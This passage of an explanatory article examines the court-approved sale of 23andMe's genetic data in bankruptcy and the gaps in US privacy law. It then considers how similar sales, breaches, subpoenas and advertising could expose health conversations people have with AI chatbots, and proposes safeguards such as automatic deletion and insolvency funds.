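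The result was reasonable for a sale to the company's co-founder, who was keeping the same staff and privacy policy. The reasoning is more worrying, because a less trustworthy buyer could try the same two steps. Walsh noted that the laws could still stop a company from moving data into an affiliate that markets drugs, but nobody knows whether they would have stopped Regeneron.

Richards concluded that it was "highly unlikely" that a typical customer knew they were agreeing to a sale in bankruptcy, as quoted in Loeb & Loeb's *23andMe Bankruptcy* (2025). The company had updated its privacy statement 22 times since 2007, and many customers rarely logged in. He recommended asking each customer for consent before the transfer, or at least before TTAM used their data.

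The law firm Loeb & Loeb considered this unrealistic. It argued that 23andMe could have sold itself a year earlier without any such proceeding, and that a bankruptcy sale isn't necessarily more dangerous than a merger.

The likely response rate was also a problem. If 30% of the 13 million customers had answered a request and 90% of those had agreed, TTAM would have received data on only 3.5 million people and might have refused to pay the agreed price.

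Walsh rejected the recommendation mainly because the company could instead have issued new shares to TTAM under a reorganisation plan, which would have transferred no data and required no consent. That would have cost perhaps $20 million, and TTAM's extra privacy promises wouldn't have applied. He was probably right about what would have happened, but this shows a weakness in the state laws. They require consent when a company sells its data but not when someone buys the company, although customers face much the same risk.

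### The buyer's conditions and the customers who left

TTAM agreed to:

- keep customers' rights to delete their data and leave research permanently
- obey privacy laws even where they exempt nonprofits
- withhold personal information from insurance companies
- accept limits on future sales, mergers and bankruptcies
- offer two years of identity-theft monitoring.

It also planned an independent privacy board. Walsh declined to add a duty to use data only in customers' best interests, because he couldn't create a body to interpret and enforce it. He suggested that Richards take the idea to lawmakers.

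California asked for the sale to be paused, but the federal appeals court refused, according to White and Williams' *23andMe Sale Update*. The sale closed on 14 July 2025, and California dropped its appeal in August, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *California Drops Appeal of 23andMe's Genetic Data Asset Sale* (2025). TTAM now runs the service as the nonprofit 23andMe Research Institute.

About 1.9 million customers, or roughly one in eight, deleted their accounts between the bankruptcy filing and the court hearing in June. That is a lot for something that takes effort, but it followed heavy publicity and warnings from state officials. The others weren't necessarily happy with the sale, since some had lost their login details, ignored the emails or died.

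### What federal law covers

HIPAA, the 1996 health privacy law, grew out of an effort to standardise electronic insurance claims, and it usually doesn't cover consumer testing companies that customers pay directly. Whether HIPAA covers a record depends on who holds it, not on how sensitive it is, so a BRCA result in a hospital's files is covered but the copy a patient uploads to an app generally isn't.

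The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 restricts some uses of the data. Health insurers can't use genetic information to deny coverage or set premiums, and employers with at least 15 employees can't use it in hiring, firing or pay. The act doesn't cover life, disability or long-term care insurance. In most states, a life insurer can therefore charge a healthy woman more because she has a BRCA variant, though Florida banned this in 2020.

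The act defines genetic information to include relatives' illnesses. If a chatbot user mentions that her mother had Huntington's disease, a large employer that obtained the conversation couldn't lawfully use that against her. The act wouldn't cover what she typed about her own drinking or depression. Disability law and health insurance rules protect some of that information, but life insurers still have considerable freedom to use it.

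The bankruptcy prompted proposals in Congress. The Don't Sell My DNA Act, introduced in May 2025 by Senators John Cornyn, Chuck Grassley and Amy Klobuchar, would require a bankrupt company to get customers' consent before selling their genetic data. The Genomic Data Protection Act, from Senators Bill Cassidy and Gary Peters, would give customers nationwide a right to have their data deleted and their samples destroyed. Neither appears to have become law by early December 2026, and both will lapse in January unless Congress passes them first. Texas passed a law in 2025 against transferring residents' genome data to companies linked to foreign adversaries, but it wouldn't affect a sale to an ordinary American buyer.

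### Giving a chatbot the whole medical record

Glenn Cohen, Ifeoma Ajunwa and Ravi Parikh argue in *When Patients Share Everything With an AI Chatbot* (*JAMA*, 2026) that people who upload their full medical records risk privacy violations, poor advice and discrimination. Cohen, a Harvard law professor, told Harvard Law Today that the records usually lose HIPAA's protection when a patient sends them to a chatbot company. The patient then depends on the company's terms, which can change.

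He also compared uploading records with a referral. A doctor who refers a patient with a breast lump to a surgeon sends the scans and the relevant history, but not a psychiatric record from ten years ago, while a patient who connects all their records to a chatbot sends that too. The chatbot may also repeat prejudiced notes, such as one that describes a Black patient in severe pain from sickle cell disease as "drug-seeking".

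Cohen accepts that chatbots can help people who face high costs and long waits, but he questions whether they need to upload everything. Sending only the relevant pages would reduce what a company could leak or sell. But patients may not know what is relevant, and could leave out a medicine that interacts with a new one.

When ChatGPT Health launched, Sara Geoghegan of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, similarly told The Record (*ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data*) that the product is "only bound by its own disclosures and promises", and that OpenAI can change its terms at any time. This is largely right about information that users share after a change. It slightly overstates OpenAI's freedom over data it already holds, because the FTC treated 1Health's retroactive change as unfair. Users would still depend on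 the FTC to notice a change and act.

### Who else can get the conversations

Courts can make a company keep conversations or hand them over. OpenAI had to preserve newly deleted chats for the *New York Times* copyright case until September 2025. That November, a magistrate judge ordered it to give the other side 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. The lawyers have to keep the conversations confidential, but removing names does little to protect people who have described a rare illness, their job and their town.

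Police can also seek a particular user's conversations, and OpenAI's policy is to require a warrant before it discloses their content. Talking to a chatbot doesn't create the legal privilege that can protect conversations with a doctor or lawyer. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled that a fraud defendant's exchanges with Claude weren't privileged, even though he had later shared them with his lawyers. With a warrant like the one for GEDmatch, police might demand the names of everyone in a state who had asked a chatbot about abortion pills.

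A company that sells advertising has a reason to use its users' health conversations itself. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. It promised not to show ads near conversations about health and not to sell conversations to advertisers. Before the test, Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology told The Record that the separation between health data and ChatGPT's other memories needed to be "airtight". OpenAI ended the separate health space in July, so users now depend more on its promise not to use their connected records to target advertising. The FTC can act if a company breaks such a promise. In 2023 it acted against the prescription discount company GoodRx and the therapy company BetterHelp for sharing health information with advertising platforms.

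If hackers steal the data, the FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule may require a company outside HIPAA to tell customers within 60 days. The rule covers personal health records that can draw information from several sources, so it probably covers a chatbot connected to hospital records and a fitness app but may not cover one that only receives typed questions. State breach laws could still apply in that case.

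Washington state has one of the strongest health data laws, which has applied to most companies since March 2024. It covers information that reveals or implies something about a person's health, requires companies to get separate permission before selling it, and lets people sue. New York's legislature passed a similar bill, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it in December 2025.

Washington's law, however, lets a company transfer health data without that permission in a merger or bankruptcy if the buyer takes over the business and follows the law. Loeb & Loeb report that Richards thought this exception made the 23andMe sale less likely to violate health data laws. Chatbot users may therefore have even weaker grounds to block a sale than 23andMe's customers had.

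### Which safeguards would work for chatbots

DNA and conversations with an AI create different dangers. Nobody can change their DNA after a breach, and it also reveals information about their children and siblings. A conversation about a sprained ankle soon stops mattering, but years of conversations can reveal an abortion, an affair, a debt, a plan to leave a job, and fears about things that never happened.

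Limits on what a buyer can do with the data would transfer well to AI health advice, provided they apply however the company changes hands. A law could require any new owner to keep the old promises about existing conversations and to ask users before using those conversations for something new. It should cover share sales and reorganisation plans as well as data sales, or companies will choose whichever form avoids the rule. It would also have to cover models already trained on the conversations, since a buyer would usually get those too.

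Deletion rights matter, but most of 23andMe's customers didn't use them even during a widely reported bankruptcy. Automatic deletion would protect more people, and it suits conversations better than DNA results, which stay useful for life. Someone who has two health conversations a week would have 520 on record after five years. If the company deleted each one after a year, a thief or a buyer would find about 104. People with long-term illnesses may want the chatbot to remember more, so they should be able to choose a longer period.

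If Congress barred insurers and employers from obtaining health conversations, the ban would still protect people after a breach or a sale, because it would bind insurers and employers, not just the chatbot company. Life insurers object to similar bans on genetic data because people who know they are at high risk may buy more cover, which raises prices for everyone else. That objection is weaker here, since an insurer could still ask applicants about their health. A ban wouldn't stop a criminal from using the conversations for blackmail, so companies would still need good security.

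The safeguard 23andMe most obviously lacked was a plan for insolvency. A regulator could require a company to set money aside for security, deletion and breach claims while it can still afford to. At $5 a customer, 23andMe would have needed $75 million for its 15 million customers, slightly more than its American breach settlements. OpenAI or Anthropic could easily meet this requirement, but a start-up might struggle, and start-ups are more likely to fail. Babylon, a British company with a symptom-checking chatbot, collapsed in 2023. Character Technologies may be the next case, if Bot Mutiny's report of its bankruptcy is correct, and its records would include what teenagers told characters that posed as therapists.
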